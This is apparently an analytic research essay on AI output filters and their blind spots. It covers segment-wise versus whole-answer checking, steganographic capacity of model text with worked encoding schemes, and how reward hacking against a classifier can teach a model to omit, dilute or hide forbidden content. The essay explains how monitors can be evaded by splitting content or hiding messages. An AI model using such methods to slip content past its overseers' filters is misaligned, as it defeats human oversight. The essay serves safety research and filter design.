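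The same report tested a filter that could easily be mistaken for a segment filter. To compare running times, the team divided answers into chunks of 32 tokens, but each time a chunk arrived, they gave the filter the entire answer so far. The chunks determined how often the filter ran, not how much it read. A product description that mentions "checking in chunks" could describe either kind of filter.

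HaloGuard 2.0, the filter that Lenin and colleagues built, stops an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The lower threshold is meant to catch gradual drift, but the rule doesn't add up scores over time as the running sum did. It can catch drift only if the score itself rises as the evidence accumulates, so an answer whose tokens all score 0.6 would pass at any length.

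HaloGuard's limited input length also reintroduces segment boundaries. Lenin and colleagues trained it on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. For longer answers, they score one window at the start and another at the end, and where the two overlap they keep the higher score. This catches an openly harmful passage at either end but doesn't combine clues from the two windows, so on a long answer HaloGuard behaves partly like a segment filter with very large segments. The same would be true of any running-prefix filter whose operator splits texts that are too long for it.

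*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from a second Alibaba team, describes a filter that needs no separate language model because, like Anthropic's probe, it reads the guarded model's activations. One version scores each token's activations separately. Two others also keep a running summary of earlier activations and update it at every token. If an operator has one of these two report a score only every ten tokens, for example, the summary still includes the nine in between.

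The summary improved detection of harmful answers. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the version without the summary scored 0.795 with one of the guarded models, and the versions with it scored 0.833 and 0.860. The Streaming Content Monitor, which runs a separate language model with one classifier for tokens and another for the sequence, scored 0.782 in the same set of tests. PGuard slowed the output of the largest model tested by at most 2.26%.

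The limitations that *PGuard* lists apply to any filter of this type. If an attack produces harmful text without leaving an informative trace in the activations, the filter may miss it. The paper also tested a cascade in which a second filter reviewed only the text PGuard flagged. The second filter removed false alarms but caught nothing that PGuard had missed.

### Training examples that are harmful from the start

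All of these filters have access to text from several segments, but they have to learn from examples how to combine it, and the usual examples offer little opportunity to learn this. In the first training set that Lenin and colleagues assembled, 141,599 of the 144,721 harmful answers (97.8%) were harmful from the first token. They consider this natural, because a model that is willing to answer a harmful question tends to start answering straight away.

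This led the early version of their filter to rely on the prompt. In the test on matched pairs, where the unsafe answer became harmful only partway through, the filter flagged both answers in 45.8% of the pairs and neither in 40.4%. When it flagged a harmful answer, it typically did so about 40 tokens before the harmful part began, so it can't have been reacting to the harm.

Lenin and colleagues then wrote a second training set, in which about half of the harmful answers begin with safe text. A filter trained further on this set got much better at detecting the point where an answer turned harmful, but its overall accuracy fell. As a compromise, they released a filter that averages the weights of the old and new ones. In an earlier round of the same experiment, this kind of averaged filter detected the turning point in 47.6% of cases, compared with 72.6% for the retrained filter alone. The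 averaged filter's overall accuracy was 81.0, compared with 76.3 for the retrained one.

Even the second set doesn't train a filter much to detect dilution. Each answer in it joins a safe opening to a separately generated harmful continuation, so the harm begins at a definite place. The three clues have no such place, except that the third completes the group, and on its own it is as harmless as the other two. Training only on examples with a clear turning point would not particularly encourage a filter to combine clues.

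The Qwen Team's method for labelling its training data comes closer to what is needed. It marks a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations that other models write from that point are unsafe or controversial, and if a judge model also labels the text up to that token unsafe. Since the judge reads the whole text so far, it could in principle mark the third clue. This would help only if the training data included texts that build up in this way.

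The same problem affects tests of how early filters react. *PGuard* reports that 86.3% of the unsafe answers it detected were flagged within the first tenth of their length. This suggests that most of the test answers were recognisably harmful almost from the beginning. The percentage also excludes answers the filter missed, which would be most likely to include those whose harmful content accumulates slowly.

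### Where boundaries remain

Segment filters, which judge each segment in isolation, seem uncommon among the filters that researchers publish. Lenin and colleagues compare eight designs, including their own and Anthropic's, and none works this way. Five read the finished answer, and three score every token using the earlier tokens as context.

However, the comparison covers only designs, and operators decide how to use them. An operator who wants quick verdicts can give a filter meant for finished answers one paragraph at a time. NVIDIA's default settings are an example of this arrangement in widely available software. The comparison doesn't show how many operators use it. Segment filters probably result more from how operators configure existing filters than from anyone deciding to build one.

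A filter that reads complete answers may still not cover earlier messages, the model's reasoning or the commands the model sends to other software. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the whole conversation, so it can compare an answer with what the model wrote several messages earlier. HaloGuard reads one prompt and one answer, and Lenin and colleagues leave the scoring of whole conversations to future work. They trained HaloGuard only on final answers, not on the reasoning that precedes them. They also exclude commands to other software, known as tool calls, unless these calls appear in the text of the answer.

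A filter that reads a whole conversation still starts over with the next one. Some testers in Anthropic's 2025 trial divided a harmful task into parts that each looked innocent, and a user could ask for such parts in separate sessions or from separate accounts. The bound on leakage over several answers then applies to conversations, so a limit on each conversation doesn't limit what they reveal together. To catch this, an operator would have to keep a record of each user's earlier conversations and recognise when several accounts belong to the same person.

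These outer boundaries matter more for human attackers than for habits learned in training. In reinforcement learning, a model usually earns its reward for a single conversation or task and has no memory of the others. It therefore has little opportunity to learn to divide content between sessions, and no way to ensure that the same reader receives all the parts. Within one long task, it has both the opportunity to divide content and the means to get all the parts to the same reader. A model working as an agent may write hundreds of messages, files and tool calls before it receives a reward, and it can read its own earlier output. A filter that checks each of those pieces separately is a segment filter for the task as a whole, even if it reads every piece in full.

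## How much hidden information can ordinary text carry?

To hide shares of a secret, or any other code, a model would have to put them into wording that looks normal. Information theory gives a limit on how much such wording can hold, and shows that below this limit even a filter that reads the whole text can miss the message.

### Leaking programs and watched prisoners

The problem is older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program on private data without letting it pass the data to outsiders. Blocking its files and messages isn't enough. If the program alternates between heavy and light computation, for example, another program on the same machine can read the changes in speed as ones and zeros. Lampson called such paths covert channels. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, gives locks, power consumption and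 the timing of events as other examples.

Lampson also considered output that is supposed to leave the machine, such as the bill for a computing service, in which a dishonest program could encode a customer's data. A language model's answer is likewise meant to reach the reader, and the covert channel is the choice among equally good wordings.

In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the problem using two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape but can write to each other only through a warden. The warden stops anything suspicious, so an openly encrypted letter would fail. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, distinguish a passive warden, who only reads the letters, from an active one, who also alters them. An output filter is a passive warden, while a program that paraphrases the model's answers would be an active one.

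### A measure of detectability

Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. Some texts come from the ordinary distribution $P_C$ and others from $P_S$, the distribution of texts with hidden messages. The warden sees one text and has to decide which distribution it came from. Cachin measured the security of a hiding method by the KL divergence between the two:

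$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x) \log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}.$$

The logarithm is the same kind of evidence that the running sum adds up segment by segment, but with the two hypotheses swapped. The divergence is therefore the average evidence, in bits, that an ordinary text gives of being ordinary. If it is zero, the method is perfectly secure, because the two distributions are identical and no test can do better than guessing. If it is at most $\epsilon$, a filter that never flags an ordinary text must miss at least a fraction $2^{-\epsilon}$ of the texts with hidden messages, which is 93% when $\epsilon$ is 0.1 bits.

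In this formula $x$ is the complete text, so a perfectly secure method defeats even running-prefix and exchange filters, whereas secret sharing defeats only filters that see too few of the shares. But the guarantee covers only the text. A probe like Anthropic's might still find traces of the hidden message in the model's activations.

### Freedom in the next token

A text can hide information only where it could have gone differently. After "Paris is the capital of", nearly all the probability is on one token, and a writer who picks another will stand out. Suppose that after "The morning was", a model gives "cold" a probability of 1/2, "bright" 1/4, and "quiet" and "wet" 1/8 each. Entropy measures this freedom in bits:

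$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 = 1.75.$$

Entropy limits capacity because each word must keep its usual frequency. If all messages are equally likely and "cold" has to appear half the time, then on average half of the messages must lead to "cold". Seeing it rules out only the other half, which gives one bit of information. "Wet" appears one time in eight, so seeing it can narrow the messages to an eighth, which gives three bits. The entropy is the average number of bits over the four words, weighted by how often each word appears.

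Wang and Moulin proved that the capacity of perfectly secure steganography equals the entropy of the cover text if the sender can write anything and the warden reads messages without altering them. They assumed that symbols are drawn independently from one distribution. Text does not meet this assumption, but the limit for a single token has the same form.

They also calculated the capacity when the sender has to stay close to an existing text. If the text is a series of fair coin flips and the sender may change at most one in ten, the capacity falls from 1 bit per flip to 0.47. A model that has to give a correct and useful answer is similarly restricted. It can vary the wording but not the facts, so it has much less freedom than it appears to. If the sender can choose all the flips but an active warden then reverses one in ten at random, the capacity falls to 0.53 bits per flip.

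### How a key preserves the probabilities

To reach the limit, the sender must use the message to choose the words without changing how often each word appears. One way is to divide eight numbered slots among the four words in proportion to their probabilities.

| Word | Slots | Probability | Messages still possible, out of 8 | Bits conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |
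| bright | 4, 5 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| quiet | 6 | 1/8 | 1 | 3 |
| wet | 7 | 1/8 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the message is 5, from a range of 0 to 7. The sender and receiver share a key, which is a list of random numbers in the same range, and the next number on the list is 6. The sender adds the two to get 11, subtracts 8 to return to the range, and writes the word in slot 3, which is "cold". That word fills slots 0 to 3, so the receiver knows only that the slot was one of those four. Subtracting 6 from each, then adding 8 to return to the range, gives 2, 3, 4 and 5 as possible messages, and later words narrow these down to one.

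The warden doesn't have the key. Each of the eight key numbers is equally likely, so each of the eight slots is too, whatever the message. "Cold" therefore appears half the time, just as it would if there were no message. Secret sharing uses the same arithmetic, with the key as one share and the text as the other, except that here the text reads like normal prose.

*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) describes a full-scale version of this idea. The method treats the whole message as one large number, divides the range of possible numbers among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and shifts the message by a fresh random amount at every step. Without the shift, the probabilities would be slightly distorted, because each token must get a whole number of the possible values. A 16-bit message has 65,536 possible values, for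 example, and a token with a probability of 0.65 should get 42,598.4 of them. The random shifts remove this error. In practice, a program generates the shifts from a short key, so the security guarantee holds only against wardens with limited computing power.

### Couplings

A method like this can be written as a table of probabilities for each combination of message and word. The table below shows these probabilities for a single encrypted bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

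| | cold | bright | quiet | wet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit is 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bit is 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |

The row totals are the probabilities of the messages, and the column totals are those of ordinary text. Any table with these totals is a coupling of the two distributions. In *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, Sam Sokota and colleagues (2024) state two theorems that Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved in 2023. The first is that an encoding is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. The second is that the most efficient perfectly secure encodings are those whose coupling has the lowest entropy.

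The first theorem is almost a restatement of the definition, since perfect security means that the column totals are right. It applies equally to a code that a model learned in training: if the code is perfectly secure, it is a coupling, whether or not anyone designed it. The second follows from an identity that *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) gives for two variables:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

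The left side is how much the text reveals about the message. The first two terms on the right are fixed, so the sender can convey more only by lowering the third, the entropy of the table. In the example it is 1.75 bits, so the word conveys 1 + 1.75 − 1.75 = 1 bit. If the sender ignored the message and chose words at random, every column would split evenly between the rows, the entropy of the table would be 2.75 bits, and the word would convey 1 + 1.75 − 2.75 = 0 bits.

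With this table, a sender encoding a 1 can still choose among three words, but that choice carries none of the message. Sokota and colleagues use such leftover choices to encode more of it, which here would recover the missing 0.75 bits.

Finding the best table exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. According to Sokota and colleagues, the best fast approximation comes within about 0.53 bits of the optimum. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) counts this kind of loss as a weakness of the approach because it can recur at every step, though it cites an older bound of 1 bit. In Yan and Murawaki's tests on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, a coupling method used 71% of the available entropy, while their own method used 99.98%.

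### Bits per token in practice

Since the best methods now use nearly all the entropy, capacity depends mostly on how predictable the model's text is. Yan and Murawaki hid 5.93 bits per token in text from GPT-2. In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, Pang and Bai (2026) used 98% to 99% of the entropy of three newer instruction-following models, but hid only 0.67 to 1.60 bits per token. They explain that large models often put most of the probability on a few tokens. The task probably matters too, because GPT-2 was continuing excerpts of web text while the newer models were answering requests.

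Two methods from 2025, SparSamp and Shimmer, hid nearly as much information per token. SparSamp hid 5.74 bits per token in Yan and Murawaki's tests on GPT-2. In Pang and Bai's tests on Llama 3, SparSamp hid 0.63 bits per token and Shimmer hid 0.57.

A 500-bit message holds 62 characters at eight bits each, or about 60 words if the sender first compresses the text with GPT-2. The table shows how many tokens such a message needs on average, and how much hidden data would fit in 607 tokens, the average length of an answer in Anthropic's sample. The two rates from *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Jiang, 2026) are for English text from a small version of Llama 3.2.

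| Model and test | Bits per token | Tokens for 500 bits | Bits in 607 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Yan and Murawaki | 5.93 | 85 | 3,600 |
| Llama 3.2, Jiang, new method | 2.67 | 188 | 1,620 |
| Qwen2, Pang and Bai | 1.60 | 313 | 970 |
| Mistral, Pang and Bai | 0.79 | 633 | 480 |
| Llama 3, Pang and Bai | 0.67 | 747 | 410 |
| Llama 3.2, Jiang, older method | 0.50 | 1,000 | 300 |

At the Llama 3 rate, an average answer is too short to carry the 500-bit message. But the secret digit from the story is only 3.32 bits, which would fit in about five tokens.

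These rates also depend on how tokens are sampled. All three teams let the model choose among all possible tokens, with their original probabilities. When Jiang limited the choice to the 16 most likely tokens, the new method's rate fell from 2.67 to 1.67 bits. If an operator always takes the most likely token, ordinary text has no entropy, and a perfectly secure method cannot hide anything in it.

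A sender who doesn't need perfect security can hide more bits per token than the entropy. One method Jiang tested drops every token that might confuse the receiver and shifts the probability to rarer ones. It hid 4.28 bits per token, or 117% of the entropy, but its text diverged so much from ordinary text that a filter with access to both distributions could detect it within a few tokens.

The exact methods seem hard to detect. Yan and Murawaki asked three people to pick out texts with hidden messages from an equal mix of texts with and without them. They were right between 46.6% and 50.6% of the time, no better than guessing. Classifiers trained for the task did about as badly. But Jiang cites a 2026 study that detected two older methods because rounding had removed some very improbable tokens. The length of a text may also be a clue, since with these methods the text ends as soon as the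 message is complete.

### When the receiver splits the text differently

The receiver gets only the text, which can often be split into tokens in more than one way. In an example from Jiang, the text so far is "I'll call you this", and both "week" and "weekend" are possible next tokens. If the sender picks "week" and then "end", the receiver reads a single token, "weekend", uses the wrong probabilities, and cannot recover the message.

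This accident has a probability of 8 in a million, and at most 11 in 1,000 tokens in Jiang's generated texts were split in an unusual way. The sender still has to allow for such accidents at every step, because when it writes "week", the text that follows hasn't been chosen yet. Jiang proved that if the receiver tracks only one way of splitting the text, an exact and error-free method cannot hide information in the choice between stopping at "week" and going on. Such choices make up 0.44 of the 5.62 bits of entropy at this step. Across English, Chinese and Japanese, the loss was 7.2% to 9.0%.

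Jiang's method loses no more than this minimum. The shared key determines whether a token stops, which the receiver can reproduce, and the message determines everything else. The older method, SyncPool, groups tokens that begin alike and uses the key to select a token within the group. This is very wasteful in English because most word tokens begin with a space and the space is also a token by itself, so most of the vocabulary is in one group.

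A model that reads back its own reasoning doesn't have this problem, because it receives the same tokens it wrote. The problem could return if the model saved the text to a file or sent it to another model that had to split it into tokens again.

### When the hider's model of ordinary text is wrong

Perfect security requires knowing the exact probabilities of ordinary text. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) points out that nobody knows these probabilities for photographs and other digital media. Under the square root law, a hider with an imperfect model will almost certainly be detected if the hidden message grows faster than the square root of the amount of material. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives an example in which four times as much material holds only twice as many bits at the same risk. If 1,000 tokens could safely hold 100 bits,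 100,000 tokens could hold 1,000 bits, and the rate would fall from 0.1 bits per token to 0.01.

As a hider alters a larger fraction of word choices, the evidence of hiding grows faster than the message. Suppose ordinary text uses "but" and "however" equally often, and a hider's code shifts this to 55% and 45%. Each use gives a filter that has both distributions 0.005 units of evidence on average (using natural logarithms), so a running sum reaches an alarm level of 3 after about 600 uses. Doubling the shift, to 60% and 40%, quadruples the evidence per use, so the sum reaches the alarm level after about 150 uses. The amount hidden is roughly proportional to the number of choices altered, but the evidence per use is proportional to the square of the altered fraction. To keep the total evidence constant over $n$ tokens, the hider must reduce that fraction in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which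 leaves a message proportional to $\sqrt{n}$.

The law has exceptions. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) puts the limit a little higher, at about $\sqrt{n} \log n$ bits, and adds that a hider who can write the material, instead of changing it at random places, can avoid the limit entirely. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns against treating the law as universal. In some mathematical models, the message can grow in proportion to the material, and researchers disagree about which models are realistic.

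If "ordinary" text means whatever the language model would have written anyway, the hider can know its exact distribution. This is why the methods above hide information at a fixed rate per token, however long the text is. A filter couldn't identify the texts with hidden messages by comparing them with human writing, because the model's imperfections would show in all of its output, with or without a message.

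A code that a model learned in training would probably be imperfect. Jiang's measurements suggest how quickly imperfections add up. One inexact method diverged from ordinary text by 0.102 units per token, so the running sum would need at least 30 tokens on average to reach 3. Another diverged by only 0.0035 and would need at least 850. Both figures assume that the filter has an exact description of how the hider writes and how the model normally writes. Filters trained to recognise forbidden topics don't calculate such a sum. Developers could compare a model with a copy from before training, but training also changes a model's wording for many reasons unrelated to hiding information.

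### What a trained model would lack

Engineers designed all of these methods, which work outside the language model. Pang and Bai's method, for example, replaces the program that draws the next token at random from the model's probabilities. The model can't control that draw and can only change the probabilities, perhaps by making "cold" nearly certain when the secret digit is odd and nearly impossible when it is even. Averaged over all digits, "cold" might still appear half the time. For any one digit, though, the text would be less varied, and someone who asked for the same story many times might notice.

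The methods also require the receiver to do more than read the text. Pang and Bai assume that both sides share a key and can compute the full set of probabilities for every token. Jiang adds that the two computations must agree to the last bit, which requires a fixed order of operations. A human reader has neither the key nor the probabilities. A grader who only reads the answer lacks them too, and so can't reward what it hides. The reported capacities therefore don't measure how much hidden information a model could get to an ordinary user. They are more relevant when the receiver is a program or a model that has learned the same code, and experiments are needed to find out whether training can produce such a code.

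A cruder method, which Wang and Moulin attribute to Cachin, needs no probabilities. The two sides agree on a rule that turns any text into a number, and the sender goes through ordinary texts until one gives the right number. For a secret digit, this takes ten tries on average. Reinforcement learning could do something similar if the grader applied such a rule. But each extra bit doubles the average number of tries, to about a million for a 20-bit message, so a longer code would need rewards for partial success.

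So space is not much of an obstacle for short messages. The freedom in choosing five tokens is enough to encode a digit, and even the most predictable model in the table has that much freedom in a single sentence. Finding a code that the reader shares is harder.

If the filter reads only segments, the model and its reader might be able to use an earlier part of the text instead of a separate key. For example, the reader could derive a random number from the wording of the first segment, and the model could add this number to the message before choosing words in the ninth. If the number is equally likely to take any value and is otherwise unrelated to the ninth segment, the two segments act as shares of the message, both in ordinary wording. A segment filter then has nothing to detect, but a running-prefix filter could decode the message if its developers knew the code. The model would still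 have to learn both halves of the code at once.

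## What happens when a classifier's score becomes the reward?

A filter is also a trained model, and it makes mistakes. If an operator uses it only to check finished output, its error rate depends on how often it misjudges ordinary text. Training a language model against the filter changes that rate, because training makes high-scoring text more common, and some text scores well because the filter misjudges it.

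The scoring scheme for the story about the secret digit left this out by assuming that the filter flags every open statement of the digit. Suppose instead that it misses one in a hundred. When the digit earns 5 points, an open statement that the filter misses scores 15, since it gets no penalty and loses no quality. Dilution scores 14, encoding 13 and omission 10. If a training run contains 500 open statements, the filter will miss about five, and training will reinforce whatever those five have in common, perhaps an unusual phrase. A model could therefore learn to pass a segment filter without spreading or disguising anything.

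### Why a learned score misleads

Most research on this problem concerns reward models, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers so that the score predicts which answer people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss several ways in which such a score can part from what it stands for. The simplest is noise. Suppose the score is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed around zero. An answer with score $\hat x$ then has an expected true quality of

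$$E[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If true quality and scoring error have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 has a true quality of 2 on average, because selecting for high scores favors errors that raise the score as well as good answers. But average true quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't explain why training against a score eventually makes a model worse.

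This requires the relation between score and quality to change as the model's output moves away from the reward model's training examples. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They compare this to a score that ignores something relevant. A segment filter's score has this flaw by design, since it ignores how the segments relate to one another.

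### A curve that rises and then falls

Measuring the decline with human raters would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. Then they trained a language model by reinforcement learning to score well on one of the small reward models, and tracked the score the large reward model gave its answers, which they treated as the true reward.

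The true reward rose and then fell, and it depended on how far the language model had moved from its starting point. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model, now using natural logarithms. For reinforcement learning, the team found that

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data and the starting model has a reward of zero. (The formula fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

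The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \ln d$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, for example, the slope is zero when $\ln d = 0.7/0.3$, so the true reward peaks near $d = 10.3$. The true reward falls back to zero when $\ln d = 1/0.3$, near $d = 28$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |
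| 40 | 1,600 | −4.3 |

Meanwhile, the score from the small reward model kept rising, roughly in proportion to $d$. By $d = 40$ the model was worse than when training began, but a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.2 in the example moves the peak from 10.3 to about 55, so a better classifier allows much more training before the decline. Making the language model larger had little effect, with the 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameter models peaking at almost the same distance.

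The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect of retraining the reward model. If developers retrained it on fresh labels at $k$ evenly spaced points, and the constants stayed the same, the true reward would rise by $\beta d \ln k$. Four rounds would add 4.3 at the old peak. For a segment filter, fresh labels would help with errors inside a segment, such as the unusual phrase, but not with content that can't be recognized from any single segment.

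The curve shows only an average decline, so we can't use it to tell whether a model would omit, dilute or encode forbidden content. Both reward models in these experiments read the complete answer, so a model would have gained nothing by splitting content across chunks. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the score deliberately, and that the formula may not hold for models that are.

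### Later measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of labelled data limits the gain. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons, and the trained model may have a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting one. The gain in true reward is then at most

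$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln(pM)$, more optimisation can't improve the result much and may exploit errors. Because of the logarithm, data helps slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\ln M$ from 6.4 to 12.6. Five hundred times as much data thus doubles the safe divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

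The square root of $\ln M$ closely fit their experimental results over that range, though plain $\ln M$ fit almost as well. They tested two methods that select or reweight finished samples, and left full training runs to future work. The choice of method matters because methods differ greatly in how much divergence they need. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than picking the best of many samples, for both the improvement and the decline.

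KL divergence is an unreliable warning sign of over-optimisation, even among similar training runs. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports severe over-optimisation in a model with 2.8 billion parameters at divergences where models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not show it. The true reward curve can also vary in shape. For methods such as picking the best of several samples, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that under certain conditions the curve has at most one turning point, which can be a low point instead of a peak.

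A model can also get worse almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on legal questions with an imperfect reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007. If this is an average per token, as training software often reports, it comes to about 2 over a 300-token answer, which is still a small change. In a larger test after training, 141 of 320 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

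These habits are typical of reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists wordiness, agreeing with the user and made-up reasoning as strategies that together widen the gap between measured and true reward. All of them are much easier to find by chance than a way to coordinate several segments.

### Toxicity classifiers

Research on toxic language is more direct evidence about forbidden content, because a toxicity classifier does the same job as an output filter. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used such classifiers to remove toxic documents from the training data, to choose among finished outputs, and to steer the model while it wrote. None of these methods was reinforcement learning. For harmless prompts, the original model had a 44% chance of producing at least one continuation classified as toxic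 in 25 tries. Choosing among up to four outputs with a separate classifier lowered this to 5%.

Human raters then confirmed that toxicity had fallen. After the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 were false alarms, many of them caused by mentions of particular groups. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most heavily filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5. That model also became worse at predicting text about women and ethnic minorities, and tweets in African-American English. The classifier's errors mainly removed harmless text, and the human ratings give no sign that toxic meaning survived in disguise.

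However, the methods gave the model little opportunity to find a disguise. Choosing one of four outputs makes any particular text at most four times as common, so a disguise that the model used once in a million outputs would still appear at most four times in a million.

Reinforcement learning can change a model much more, and in one small experiment it led a model to exploit a quirk in a toxicity classifier. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to continue the prompt "This man is a" with two tokens, using only the classifier's non-toxic score as the reward. By the end of training, typical outputs were "member member" and "contributor contributor". Zhao and colleagues attribute the repetition to that quirk, combined with the absence of any penalty for bad English.

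The words in these outputs are neutral, and even a reader who knew about the quirk couldn't recover an insult from them. The model had lost its fluency and learned to omit forbidden content, as the earlier comparison of rewards predicts when such content earns no reward. At two tokens, the outputs were also too short for dilution.

The same experiment shows that such training can leave rare open violations in place. Zhao and colleagues calculated the exact probability that the output would contain a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, because once the model rarely wrote those words, training had few examples to penalise.

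In a larger experiment with general reward models, a small chat model also learned an odd way to leave out harmful content. It answered a message about stealing cryptocurrency with "What a great question!" and then said that, as a neutral AI, it had no personal experiences or opinions.

### What the KL penalty does

To prevent outputs like "member member", developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. The reward becomes $r - \kappa D$, where $D$ is the KL divergence from the starting model and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. As Zhao and colleagues show, the best possible model under this reward gives each text $y$ a probability proportional to

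$$p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\kappa},$$

where $p_0(y)$ is its probability under the starting model. A text that was rare to begin with therefore needs a large advantage in reward to become common.

Suppose an exploit appears in one output in 10,000 before training and earns 10 points more than any ordinary text, all of which score the same. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the strength of the penalty matters:

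| Penalty strength $\kappa$ | The exploit's odds are multiplied by | Share of outputs after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $e^{100}$ | almost 100% |
| 1 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.03% |

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the two-token task. Penalties of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty. With a penalty of 10, the model produced varied phrases such as "world leader" and "college professor".

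Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. They caution that this may depend on the details of the training set-up. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, training with a KL penalty stayed stable, while a method without one over-optimised even at a tenth of the learning rate.

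### Why a cheap exploit can survive the penalty

The penalty depends on how improbable a change is, not on how much harm it does. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-targeted change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small. For example, a model could hide a digit using the earlier rule that turns any text into a number. If it writes only texts that give the secret digit, it is choosing from a tenth of its usual texts, so the KL divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, however long the text is. Over an answer of 607 tokens, that is less than 0.004 per token.

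Welbl and colleagues proved a related bound for filters that select among finished outputs. If the filter accepts at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of outputs, filtering raises the model's average loss per token (a standard measure of how badly it predicts text) by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$ for a document of $n$ tokens. They were concerned that a filter could remove every text about women and hardly affect this measure. For the same reason, a hidden message can matter a great deal to its reader and still have little effect on the average loss.

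In the earlier example, hiding the digit was better than omitting it whenever the digit earned more than the loss in quality, or $b > c$. With a KL penalty, the condition becomes

$$b > c + \kappa\,(D_{\text{hide}} - D_{\text{omit}}).$$

Suppose the starting model nearly always leaves the digit out, so omission incurs almost no penalty. Encoding earns 5 points, loses 2 in quality and has a divergence of 2.3, so the penalty makes it worse than omission only if $\kappa$ is above 1.3. Dilution loses 1 point in quality, and if one in 10,000 of the starting model's stories contains the three clues, always writing such stories has a divergence of 9.2. A $\kappa$ above 0.43 is then enough to prevent it. In their larger experiments, Zhao and colleagues used strengths of 0.2 and 2, which they call relatively high, with rewards of roughly the same size as in the story. In this example, 0.2 would stop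 neither strategy and 2 would stop both.

The penalty is larger for longer hidden messages. Hiding 500 bits this way has a divergence of at least 347, so even at a strength of 0.2 the penalty would be at least 69 points. A KL penalty is therefore a much better defence against hidden paragraphs than against hidden digits. It helps only if the starting model tends to omit forbidden content. If that model already dilutes or encodes the content, perhaps because it learned from texts that do, the penalty helps to preserve that behaviour.

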